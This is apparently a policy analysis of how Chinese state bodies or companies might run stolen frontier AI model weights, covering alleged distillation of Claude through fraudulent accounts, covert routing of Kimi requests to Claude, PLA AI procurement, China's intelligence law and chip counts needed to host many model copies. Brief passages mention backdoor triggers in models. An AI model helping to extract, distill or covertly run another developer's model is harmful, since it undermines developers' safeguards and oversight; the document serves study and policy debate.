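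The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of saying that the government gave orders. Awareness is also a weak claim, since the accusations had been in the news for months. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported similar accusations in April from Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reported that in July he accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5.

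Beijing may simply tolerate distillation, which helps Chinese companies. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a proposal by a legal scholar at Xiangtan University to go further, with a compulsory license that would let Chinese developers distill foreign models for a set fee even if the owners objected. The government could hardly limit itself to tolerating the use of stolen weights if its own spies had taken them.

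### Denials and doubts

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, Chan's news agency.

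A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, had already mocked the accusation about Kimi K3 in July. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, a Chinese financial news item, Xia pointed out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Moonshot would have had 15 days to distill Fable and to train and release a frontier model. That schedule makes it implausible that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's outputs, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution, because developers can add such data late, in post-training, where even a small set of examples can help.

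*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers outside the company also objected to the lack of evidence. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, makes the same complaint about the September advisory. Anthropic's figures are more specific and come from its own records, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

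Some evidence for the accusations comes from China. Cheung describes a test by a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who got Chinese models to drop their usual descriptions of themselves. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. Those two models and Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus scored at or near the top of the team's scale of suspected distillation. A model could pick up such answers without deliberate copying, because the internet is full of text from chatbots, but the results are still what one would expect if the accusations were true.

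### Chinese customers who unknowingly used Claude

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a much broader account. In it, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of distillation and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

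Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding requests from customers of its Kimi service to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, and also used such exchanges as training data. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of a similar practice. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment and that DeepSeek did not reply to a question sent outside office hours.

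Some of the customers worked for the state. One user, whom Anthropic judged probably affiliated with the PLA, asked Kimi whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. 林 mentions an engineer at a large state-owned enterprise who uploaded several Chinese companies' internal code along with working access credentials. Other forwarded traffic included material from a police case-management system.

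Anthropic still operated the model in these cases, and Moonshot was a middleman. If Moonshot had Claude's weights, it could answer the same requests on its own computers. Customers would notice no difference, and Anthropic would no longer see the traffic that exposed the scheme. So a company that already has millions of users could use a stolen model without announcing a new product. But if Anthropic is right, Moonshot sent a question about surveillance, probably from a soldier, to an American company, and China's security services might hesitate to trust such a firm with stolen weights.

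In another accusation, Anthropic says the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained a model partly on Claude transcripts bought from outside data vendors. An intelligence service could use such vendors to pass on a stolen model's answers without revealing where they came from.

### Distillation by military and defense researchers

Researchers in the armed forces and the defense industry also distill models, though their published work is modest. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In one paper, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, and used OpenAI's InstructGPT to improve another model's reasoning. In another, members of a PLA unit that may belong to the Rocket Force used GPT-3.5 to make small models that summarize code.

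Other authors intended their models for surveillance. A team at North University of China, which grew out of the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media. Engineers at the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) developed compact models that let street cameras recognize faces. Cheung thinks most such public security work starts from Chinese models, though some of those may have gained part of their ability from American ones.

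These researchers mostly wanted small tools for particular jobs. A unit that wants a code summarizer needs a batch of good answers from a frontier model, and another organization could provide those answers. The unit has no reason to run the model day after day.

The review covers only published papers, so it leaves out any secret work. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish a result, so the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. Cheung treats these experiments as a minimum for what Chinese researchers can do now.

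Some of the papers are also weak evidence of copying. Cheung presents one from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation from a model's defenses, but its title suggests that it is about planting hidden triggers in a model that many participants train together. Researchers from two PLA universities and an undisclosed unit distilled models to attack them, which is not the same as acquiring an American model's abilities. The review is fairly good evidence that military researchers know how to distill models, but weaker evidence that the PLA has its own program to copy frontier models.

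### Who sells AI to the PLA

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a broader picture based on the PLA's purchases. It covers 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used the models to extract the details, and checked some of the results by hand.

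In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more, after combining subsidiaries with their parent organizations where the subsidiaries disclosed the link. Of these, 243 (72%) were companies that declared no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions.

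State-owned enterprises won contracts worth $243 million, compared with $101 million for the companies without declared state ownership, and their average contract was more than four times as large. Eleven of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties. CETC won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92. Among the companies without declared state ownership, only iFlytek Digital won 20 or more, including one for a speech processing and translation system.

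These figures describe military AI in general more than language models. The researchers counted anything that supports AI-enabled or autonomous technology, including virtual reality, logistics systems and robots. Their data included no classified contracts, which probably cover the most sensitive systems. They also relied on what companies disclosed about their owners, and they think many supposedly private companies have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

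A later CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examined more than 9,000 public PLA requests for AI-related proposals from the same two years. The PLA seemed especially keen to attract companies that had not worked for it before. Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Some asked for software to help officers make decisions, which the PLA hopes will make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. One called for large general-purpose models that could work together on text, images, speech and code from news and government sources. A small company could hardly deliver that in six months unless it started with somebody else's model.

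### DeepSeek models in the armed forces

DeepSeek made that much easier in early 2025, when it published the weights of R1. Later that year, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identified dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek models. That is a small number for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, but it shows that military buyers were asking for a particular company's models by name.

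Private companies won most of these contracts. Cheung and Lau suggest that such companies may adapt faster than state-owned enterprises. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private company in a coal-mining region. It sells computers based mainly on Huawei processors and AI chips, and it may work on classified projects. Companies like this are integrators. They combine hardware, a model and other software into a system the customer can use, and they don't have to know how to develop a frontier model.

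The military customer can run the finished system on its own network, which makes it the operator. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so DeepSeek doesn't need to see the questions or know about the contract. The PLA could use American open-weight models in the same way.

State-owned companies and the police use DeepSeek models too. A senior engineer at a state-owned fighter aircraft design institute in Shenyang said his team used DeepSeek in its research. Police forces are testing it to analyze surveillance video and combine case data, but Cheung and Lau say the police mostly use it for basic tasks such as drafting documents.

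PLA writers disagree about how useful the models are. Supporters like their low cost and the fact that they run on Chinese chips. Skeptics worry about data leaks and manipulation, and experts at an army artillery academy warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Some of the technical claims are doubtful. The same experts reportedly called V3 more compact than R1, but the two are the same size, and DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Enthusiasm in military journals is therefore poor evidence that units use these models, or that they use them well.

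### Could a stolen model take the same route?

Language models usually reach the PLA in three steps: a developer publishes a model, an integrator adapts and installs it, and a military unit uses it. This works because the model is public, so competing companies can all download it before they bid, and the PLA can name it in a procurement notice. The same process would not work for a secret stolen model, because the secret would soon get out if the PLA let hundreds of suppliers compete to build tools on it.

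The state could give a copy of the stolen model to a single integrator cleared for classified work, which would install it under another name in a closed military facility. Far fewer people would have to know about it. But integrators are used to models that come with instructions and public software, so they might need engineers from an AI company to help get a stolen one running.

The distillation campaigns make the companies look like eager and capable recipients of stolen weights, partly because companies are easier to catch, as in the espionage cases. A Chinese developer has to send requests to Claude to distill it, and Anthropic can count those requests. The campaigns also aren't evidence of which company the government would prefer, since each company could start distilling without asking the government for anything.

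A developer could also distill the stolen model into its own next release. That release could reach the PLA through the usual integrators, who would see only an ordinary Chinese model. Only the developer would run the stolen weights, and the PLA would get some of the stolen model's abilities without having a copy. But the PLA would have to wait for the new release, and distillation might not transfer the abilities it wanted most.

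## Which Chinese bodies could be given the weights, and who would decide?

At least a dozen Chinese organizations could use a stolen frontier model. Some belong to the government or the army, some depend on city governments, and some answer mainly to their founders. The Communist Party's leaders could order any of them to run it, but a spy service might also find an operator without asking the leadership.

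### The candidates

| Organization | What it does | Who it answers to | Likeliest use of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSS and its provincial bureaus | Espionage, counterespionage, hacking | Central government and the Party's security leadership | Hacking, analysis of stolen files |
| PLA Cyberspace Force | Military hacking and network defense | Central Military Commission | Cyber operations |
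| Academy of Military Sciences | Military research and doctrine | Central Military Commission | Planning tools, weapons research |
| CETC and other defense groups | Radar, electronics, weapons | Central government, as owner | Weapons design, systems for the PLA |
| China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom | Networks and data centers | Central government, as main owner | Hosting the model for other state users |
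| Huawei | Chips, networks, AI models | Its own management | Adapting the model to Chinese chips |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Scientific research | Central government | Scientific and AI research |
| State-backed laboratories | AI research | City governments and ministries | Studying the model |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai | AI models for the public and businesses | Founders and shareholders | Better models of their own |

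The MSS's provincial and city bureaus run their own operations, as those in Jiangsu, Tianjin and Hainan did in the American espionage cases, so the thief could be a bureau far from Beijing with few AI specialists. The ministry also has a technical arm, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which looks for security flaws in software and would be a natural place to check stolen weights for hidden triggers.

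In the military, the Cyberspace Force has the clearest use for a model good at hacking. Xi Jinping created it in April 2024, when he broke up a larger branch that had also handled space and electronic warfare. The Academy of Military Sciences is a research organization, so it would more likely study a model or build planning tools with it than run a large service for other units.

The state-backed laboratories include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and two in Beijing with similar names. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops and publishes models. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence dates from 2020 and had backing from the city government and the science ministry (Johnson 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*). These laboratories depend on the state and have no customers who would notice a sudden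 improvement in their models.

The state could choose from many private developers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counts more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models openly, and warns that the set of leading ones could change within months. If the state picked the best company at the time of the theft, another might soon be a better choice.

Several of these organizations could also operate the weights together. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project to build AI agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings. The project involves Huawei, a local development zone and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. A similar partnership could supply chips, researchers and a guarded building for a stolen model.

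### What the intelligence law requires

American writers who argue that Chinese companies must help the state usually cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence agencies can commission work from outside organizations (Article 12), ask for help (Article 14), and requisition buildings and communications equipment (Article 17). People who obstruct intelligence work face up to 15 days of detention, or prosecution if the obstruction is a crime.

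Under the law, an MSS bureau could ask an AI company for engineers, who would be legally required to keep quiet. But the law doesn't mention AI models or computing clusters, and using it to take over thousands of chips for months would stretch provisions written with offices and vehicles in mind. It also has no rule for deciding between two agencies that want the same engineers.

Very little is publicly known about how agencies use the law, partly because people who receive a request have to keep it secret. Mahmood (2026) argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that Article 7 leaves Chinese researchers at American companies little choice but to comply. This is an advocacy paper, and it is careless in places. For example, Mahmood wrongly says that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers. In the American cases, the MSS mostly used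 money, jobs and front companies to get help. It may find willing partners more useful than unwilling ones.

### The two-day rule on software flaws

China's rules on software flaws, which took effect in September 2021, offer better evidence of how compulsory help works. Companies that learn of a flaw in one of their own products must report it to the industry ministry within two days. They may not tell foreigners other than the product's maker about an unpublished flaw. The ministry shares the reports with other government cybersecurity bodies. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced a route by which the reports also reach the MSS.

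An early test came in November 2021, when an Alibaba engineer found Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used piece of free software, and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the software. This was normal professional practice, but Alibaba had not promptly told the industry ministry, which suspended the company's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months. The punishment was mild, but other companies learned from it what the ministry expected.

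These rules cover software flaws but not AI models. If a company ran stolen weights and the model found flaws in the company's own products, the company would have to report them, and the MSS might learn of them that way. The rules encourage, but do not require, companies to report flaws in other companies' software, including American software. An intelligence service that wanted to learn about those flaws would need its own copy of the model or an agreement with the company running it.

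### Military-civil fusion and the Party's commissions

Military-civil fusion is a policy, not a law. Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and from 2017 he chaired a Party commission devoted to it. It works through investment funds, shared technical standards and contracts. No general statute requires companies to give the army their technology. Private companies compete for the contracts advertised in the PLA's procurement notices, which suggests that the PLA normally buys AI rather than commandeering it.

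In 2021 Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in the CNAS report *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* that the strategy was still more of an aspiration than an achievement. The PLA's recent purchases of AI suggest that the strategy has progressed since then. But a company that sells translation software to the PLA has not necessarily agreed to run a stolen model for it in secret.

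A handoff between the security services and the army would also be a transfer between separate chains of command. The MSS belongs to the civilian government and takes direction from the Party's National Security Commission, while the Central Military Commission commands the PLA. Since 2023 a third body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, has set research priorities, in a planning system that Johnson describes as increasingly centralized. Xi chairs both the security and the military commissions, so he is best placed to transfer a model from one service to the other.

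### Could a company refuse?

According to the CNAS report *Red Lines*, the Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and tolerates no independent centers of power. If so, no company could refuse an order to run stolen weights. The case of the ride-hailing company DiDi supports this view. After DiDi listed its shares in New York in 2021 despite regulators' misgivings, the regulators had its apps removed from Chinese app stores within days and later fined it more than a billion dollars.

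But DiDi went ahead with the listing, and Alibaba told the foundation first. Chinese companies often act on their own judgment, and the state often finds out afterwards. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of press reports, mentions that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot in September on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude. If the state tightly controlled these companies, it presumably would not have needed an investigation to find out which model was handling those requests.

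A company could also do the job badly on purpose, because being caught with stolen weights could bring American sanctions and drive away foreign customers. It could offer its second-best engineers, claim to be short of chips or drag out the preparations, and few officials would know enough to tell an excuse from a real problem.

A company's reasons to refuse matter most if it gets little in return. Running a model in a sealed room for the MSS would occupy scarce engineers and earn perhaps a modest fee. If the company could also use the model for its own research, it would probably want the job, given how much effort Chinese developers allegedly put into distilling American models. Unless the state keeps the benefits for itself, it may find choosing among volunteers harder than overcoming a refusal.

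### Travel limits, state money and export rules

The state tightened its hold on AI companies in 2026, most clearly by restricting travel. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes Bloomberg's coverage. Bloomberg reported in May that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. By late September, the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. China had previously reserved such limits, which fall short of a complete ban, for people like nuclear scientists and managers of state companies.

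New regulations gave the travel limits a firmer legal basis from 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the regulations allow exit bans on people who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". The limits would make a secret project easier to hide, because a researcher who knew about stolen weights would already need permission to leave, and a new restriction would not attract attention. They aren't evidence that any company is working on such a project, since governments restrict travel mainly to keep knowledge at home.

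The state has also bought into DeepSeek, though it still has little formal control. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), citing The Information, reports that state investors supplied about 27% of the money in the company's second funding round, up from 2% in the first. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found from registration records that the second-round investors together hold 17.3% of DeepSeek. The state investors among them would therefore hold just under 5% of the company. China Mobile, one of the largest state investors, would indirectly own about 1.3%.

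DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also protected himself by leading the company's first funding round, which strengthened his hold on the company, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Nearly all the other investors in that round gave up their voting rights and promised to keep their shares for five years. Eastmoney names one exception, the state's national AI investment fund. The fund's stake is small, but the exception suggests that even a company with plenty of money on offer could not treat the state like any other investor.

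Other measures affect what companies may sell. Beijing forced Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, according to InternetUA. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models. A few days later, ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. Beijing seems to want to know what leaves the country and be able to stop it, while still allowing much of it to leave.

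Registration could complicate a plan to distill a stolen model into a company's next open release. The officials who handle exports might not know about the theft and could ask where the new model came from. Someone senior would have to tell them to stop asking, or the company would need a convincing cover story.

### Is there a central AI project?

China has no publicly known project that brings its best researchers, chips and models together under one command. But in July 2026 officials and engineers presented a decades-long program to join the country's computing into one national grid, which China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) compares to electricity. A grid with thousands of ordinary users would be a poor place for a stolen model. The government could still use it to find spare chips if it later wanted to collect them in one place.

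Mahmood writes that China's computing power is, for now, spread among dozens of developers and academic institutions. The paper lists subsidized electricity, vouchers for computing time and the planned grid as early "steps toward nationalization". All three also fit ordinary industrial policy. The vouchers help small companies rent computers, which keeps more competitors in business.

Local governments also have competing interests. By July, developers in Beijing had completed government filings for 259 large models, and Shanghai had approved another 169 by the end of June, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). The filing rules cover services offered to the public, so these figures would not include a model running in a closed facility. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all plan to become globally competitive in AI, and each would presumably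 like a national project on its own territory.

Johnson calls artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work, a top priority of the Party's technology planners. They could still pursue it through grants to many separate laboratories. ChinaTalk's *Is China racing to develop AGI?* presents the wider disagreement as a debate between a believer and a skeptic, and one of the skeptic's better arguments is that China has no visible central effort.

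The newsletter's writers also disagree about what Beijing would do with a very capable model made in China. In *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), four of them estimated the chance that the state would keep a Chinese model to itself if it were as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Three chose 10%, 15% and 20%, and the fourth, Irene Zhang, chose 45%. Jordan Schneider, who chose 15%, thinks Xi has learned that the state can't produce such breakthroughs by itself. He expects the government to let ministries and trusted companies use the model first and release it more widely later.

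Zhang mainly argues that China has hidden bigger projects. It kept its nuclear and missile program highly secret at first, and in the 1960s it began moving defense factories to remote western regions. A model is easier to hide than a factory, and outsiders don't know how many AI chips China has or how busy they are. Staffing would be the hard part, because China's top AI researchers form a small circle and many have worked abroad, so she imagines the state absorbing part of Z.ai instead of building a secret laboratory from nothing.

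All four were estimating what would happen to a Chinese model, which its developer would want to sell and foreigners could legitimately buy. Openly releasing a stolen model would risk a diplomatic crisis, so a closed arrangement should be more likely in that case. Zhang's scenario, in which a company's vetted employees run the model on government premises, looks more plausible for stolen weights than for the Chinese model she had in mind.

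### A bureau's own decision or an order from the top

In the simplest case, the service that stole the weights decides what to do with them. An MSS bureau could keep the model, send it to the ministry's technical staff or approach a company it already knew. Location might affect which company it approached, since DeepSeek and Alibaba are both based in Hangzhou and the Zhejiang provincial bureau probably knows them better than a bureau in the north does. The intelligence law gives enough legal cover for a request to a company, and only a few people would need to know about it.

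A bureau acting alone would probably find only a small operator. It could borrow a dozen engineers and a few racks of chips, which is enough to use the model for hacking or for reading stolen files. It could hardly take over a large data center without the company's managers, and perhaps its state investors, noticing. It also couldn't order the army or another ministry to free up computing capacity.

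Acting alone has also become riskier since Xi cracked down on PLA units that seemed to be passing stolen technology to companies. Stealing a frontier model could damage relations with the United States far more than stealing a steel company's emails. An official would take a serious personal risk by hiding such a theft from the leadership and could expect credit for reporting it.

If the leadership took charge, it could choose any of the candidates or combine several. For the nuclear program, the Party created a special commission in 1962 under Premier Zhou Enlai, which could demand people and materials from every ministry. A similar body could take chips from the telecom companies and engineers from the private laboratories, and put them under a security official. That would take longer than using one existing organization, and many more people would learn about the stolen weights.

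The leaders would also need advice on which organization could run the model best. ChinaTalk's Lily points out that everyone with enough expertise to brief the government on AI has a stake in the competition between developers. Advisers from DeepSeek and the Shanghai laboratory might each sincerely recommend their own organization. Officials who couldn't judge the technical arguments might give copies to two organizations, or choose the one whose leaders they trusted most.

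A bureau might decide on its own to steal the weights, but senior leaders might later decide who keeps them. The bureau would first run a few copies to find out what the model could do. If the model proved useful, other agencies would want it, and the bureau would need more chips than it could borrow quietly. It would then have to ask for help from people who could take the weights away.

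## Which of these bodies have the computers and engineers?

A bureau that had stolen a frontier model could probably afford to run it. About eighty top AI chips, which cost a few million dollars, can hold even a very large model. Running thousands of copies at once or retraining the model would be harder, because few organizations in China have enough chips and most of the engineers who know how to use them work for private companies.

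### Fitting the model into memory

To run a model quickly, its operator has to keep all the weights in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. The model needs memory equal to the number of weights (also called parameters) times the bytes per weight, plus working memory for the text it is processing. Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, according to *Red Lines*. At one byte each, they take up 744 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so GLM-5 needs at least ten of them.

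*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates how many parameters closed models have from how many facts they can reproduce, using 93 open-weight models for calibration. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is 1.6 trillion, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion. The method underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer. It puts Grok 3 and Grok 4 between 0.6 and 2.2 trillion, whereas Elon Musk, whose company makes them, has implied that they have 3 trillion. Musk said Grok 5 would have 6 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*.

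The table shows the number of 80-gigabyte chips that models of different sizes need at one byte per weight. The last column adds an assumed 30% for working memory. Long documents and many simultaneous users would need more memory.

| Weights | Memory for weights | Minimum chips | Chips with working memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 9 |
| 0.744 trillion (GLM-5) | 744 GB | 10 | 13 |
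| 1.6 trillion | 1,600 GB | 20 | 26 |
| 3 trillion | 3,000 GB | 38 | 49 |
| 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 63 | 82 |
| 6 trillion | 6,000 GB | 75 | 98 |

An operator can use fewer chips than the table shows by storing the weights less precisely. *GLM-5* (2026), the paper on Z.ai's model, describes compressing most of the weights to half a byte each so that the model fits on a single Huawei server. At half a byte per weight, 32 chips could hold a 5-trillion-weight model. Compression can make a model slightly worse. If the thief copied the weights at two bytes each, the operator would need twice as many chips as the table shows or would have to compress the model first.

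### Running thousands of copies

Running a thousand copies of a model takes less than a thousand times the memory of running one, because the chips load the weights once and then work on many tasks side by side, each with its own text. The number of tokens the chips can produce per second limits how many copies they can run.

The best public measurements are for DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek got an average of 1,850 tokens per second from each Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 made for China. If each copy works at 20 tokens per second, one chip supports about 92 copies. A 5-trillion-weight model is about 7.5 times as large. If it is built similarly and slows down in proportion to its size, each chip supports about 12 copies.

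That is optimistic for a stolen model, because DeepSeek's engineers tuned their own model for chips they knew well. Agents that work on a task for hours also use far more working memory than a short chat. The table therefore also gives a figure for an operator that gets only a tenth of the ideal speed. The cost figures are based on a price of about $30,000 per chip, the average in a set of Chinese purchases described in C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. They exclude buildings, networks and electricity.

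| Copies at once | Chips, ideal | Chips at a tenth of the speed | Cost of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 82 | 82 | $2.5 million |
| 1,000 | 82 | 800 | $2.5 to $24 million |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8,000 | $24 to $240 million |
| 200,000 | 16,000 | 160,000 | $0.5 to $4.8 billion |

The smallest useful installation could therefore run about 100 to 1,000 copies, far more than the twenty or so models in the cyberattack that Lohn described. The 200,000 copies in the last row match what the American company in *AI 2027* runs for research.

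ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a similar speed. It assumes about 0.8 million tokens an hour for each H100-equivalent, a unit that rates chips by their peak speed relative to an H100. That is about 222 tokens per second, or 11 copies per chip. This figure is a rough average for all commercial use, so it supports the ideal column only loosely.

Huawei sells a suitable ready-made system, the CloudMatrix384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip running a DeepSeek model. By the same reasoning, one system could run 600 to 6,000 copies of a 5-trillion-weight model. Press reports in 2025 put the system's price at about $8 million.

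### Chips in the army and research institutes

The most detailed public evidence on the PLA's chips comes from a study by WireScreen, a corporate intelligence firm, which announced it in *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The study covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from export to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the H100 in 58. The buyers include the Cyberspace Force, the Rocket Force and the Air Force.

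The largest contract in the study, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 servers at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university that also builds supercomputers. That money would buy roughly 1,800 chips at $30,000 each, but the cluster would have about 3,800 if every server held eight, as large AI servers usually do. Either number is enough to run thousands of copies of a stolen model, if NUDT's own researchers gave up the machines.

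Most of the other known purchases are much smaller. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025, enough to hold GLM-5 but not a 5-trillion-weight model. One Cyberspace Force unit in WireScreen's study wanted A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. The PLA's language models can be small too. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a system from DataExa, a private company in Xiamen. The system's 130-billion-weight version apparently runs on six Huawei chips.

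The army also rents computing. Its Joint Logistics Support Force signed a contract worth up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) with Paratera, a commercial supplier of computing time. If a chip-hour costs 10 yuan, the full amount would rent about 230 chips for a year.

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit, found even smaller numbers at universities and research institutes, which bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Those 56 chips together could not hold the 5-trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. One buyer, an institute under the industry ministry, got four A100s. But C4ADS counted only the chips it could identify in public contracts, and sellers often hide restricted chips inside larger orders. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) found 54 procurement records over seven months at Tsinghua University alone.

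These records are a poor guide to what the state has. Some orders failed, and The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* notes that the records don't show whether the restricted chips reached the military. But the records also leave out classified purchases. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

No comparable records are public for the MSS. It may have thousands of chips, or it may rely on the police and the telecom companies for large jobs. The army's code-breakers are more likely to have large machines of their own. The buyers in WireScreen's study include the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which designs supercomputers and has long had ties to military signals intelligence. Many of its machines use chips of its own design, and adapting a stolen language model to them could take a lot of work.

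### Chips in companies and telecom groups

China as a whole has plenty of chips for a stolen model. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total, so China would have around 2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's capacity alone at about 5 million.

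It is much harder to say who owns the AI chips in China. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group, without dividing them among companies. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, many of them reduced-performance models made for the Chinese market. Alibaba also placed large orders, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. Alibaba now makes chips as well. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* reports that Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E has 96 gigabytes of memory. At that size, 53 chips could hold a 5-trillion-weight model. But chips have to keep reading the weights as they produce text, and the Zhenwu reads its memory less than a quarter as fast as Nvidia's H20, so the model would run more slowly.

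DeepSeek may soon have enough chips for the most demanding case in the table. According to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), Bloomberg reported that the company plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, though neither company has confirmed this. DeepSeek wants them to run models and still relies on Nvidia chips for training. Huawei may need more than a year to supply all the Ascend chips because memory components are scarce.

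The state telecom groups own large clusters that the government could borrow without asking a private founder. China Mobile opened a data center in Hohhot in 2024 with about 20,000 AI chips. In September 2025, Chinese state television showed a China Unicom center in Qinghai with nearly 23,000 Chinese-made chips, most of them from Alibaba. Either center could run 10,000 copies of a stolen model, even at a tenth of the ideal speed. Both centers have other customers, but a telecom company could move those customers to different machines more easily than DeepSeek could stop serving its users.

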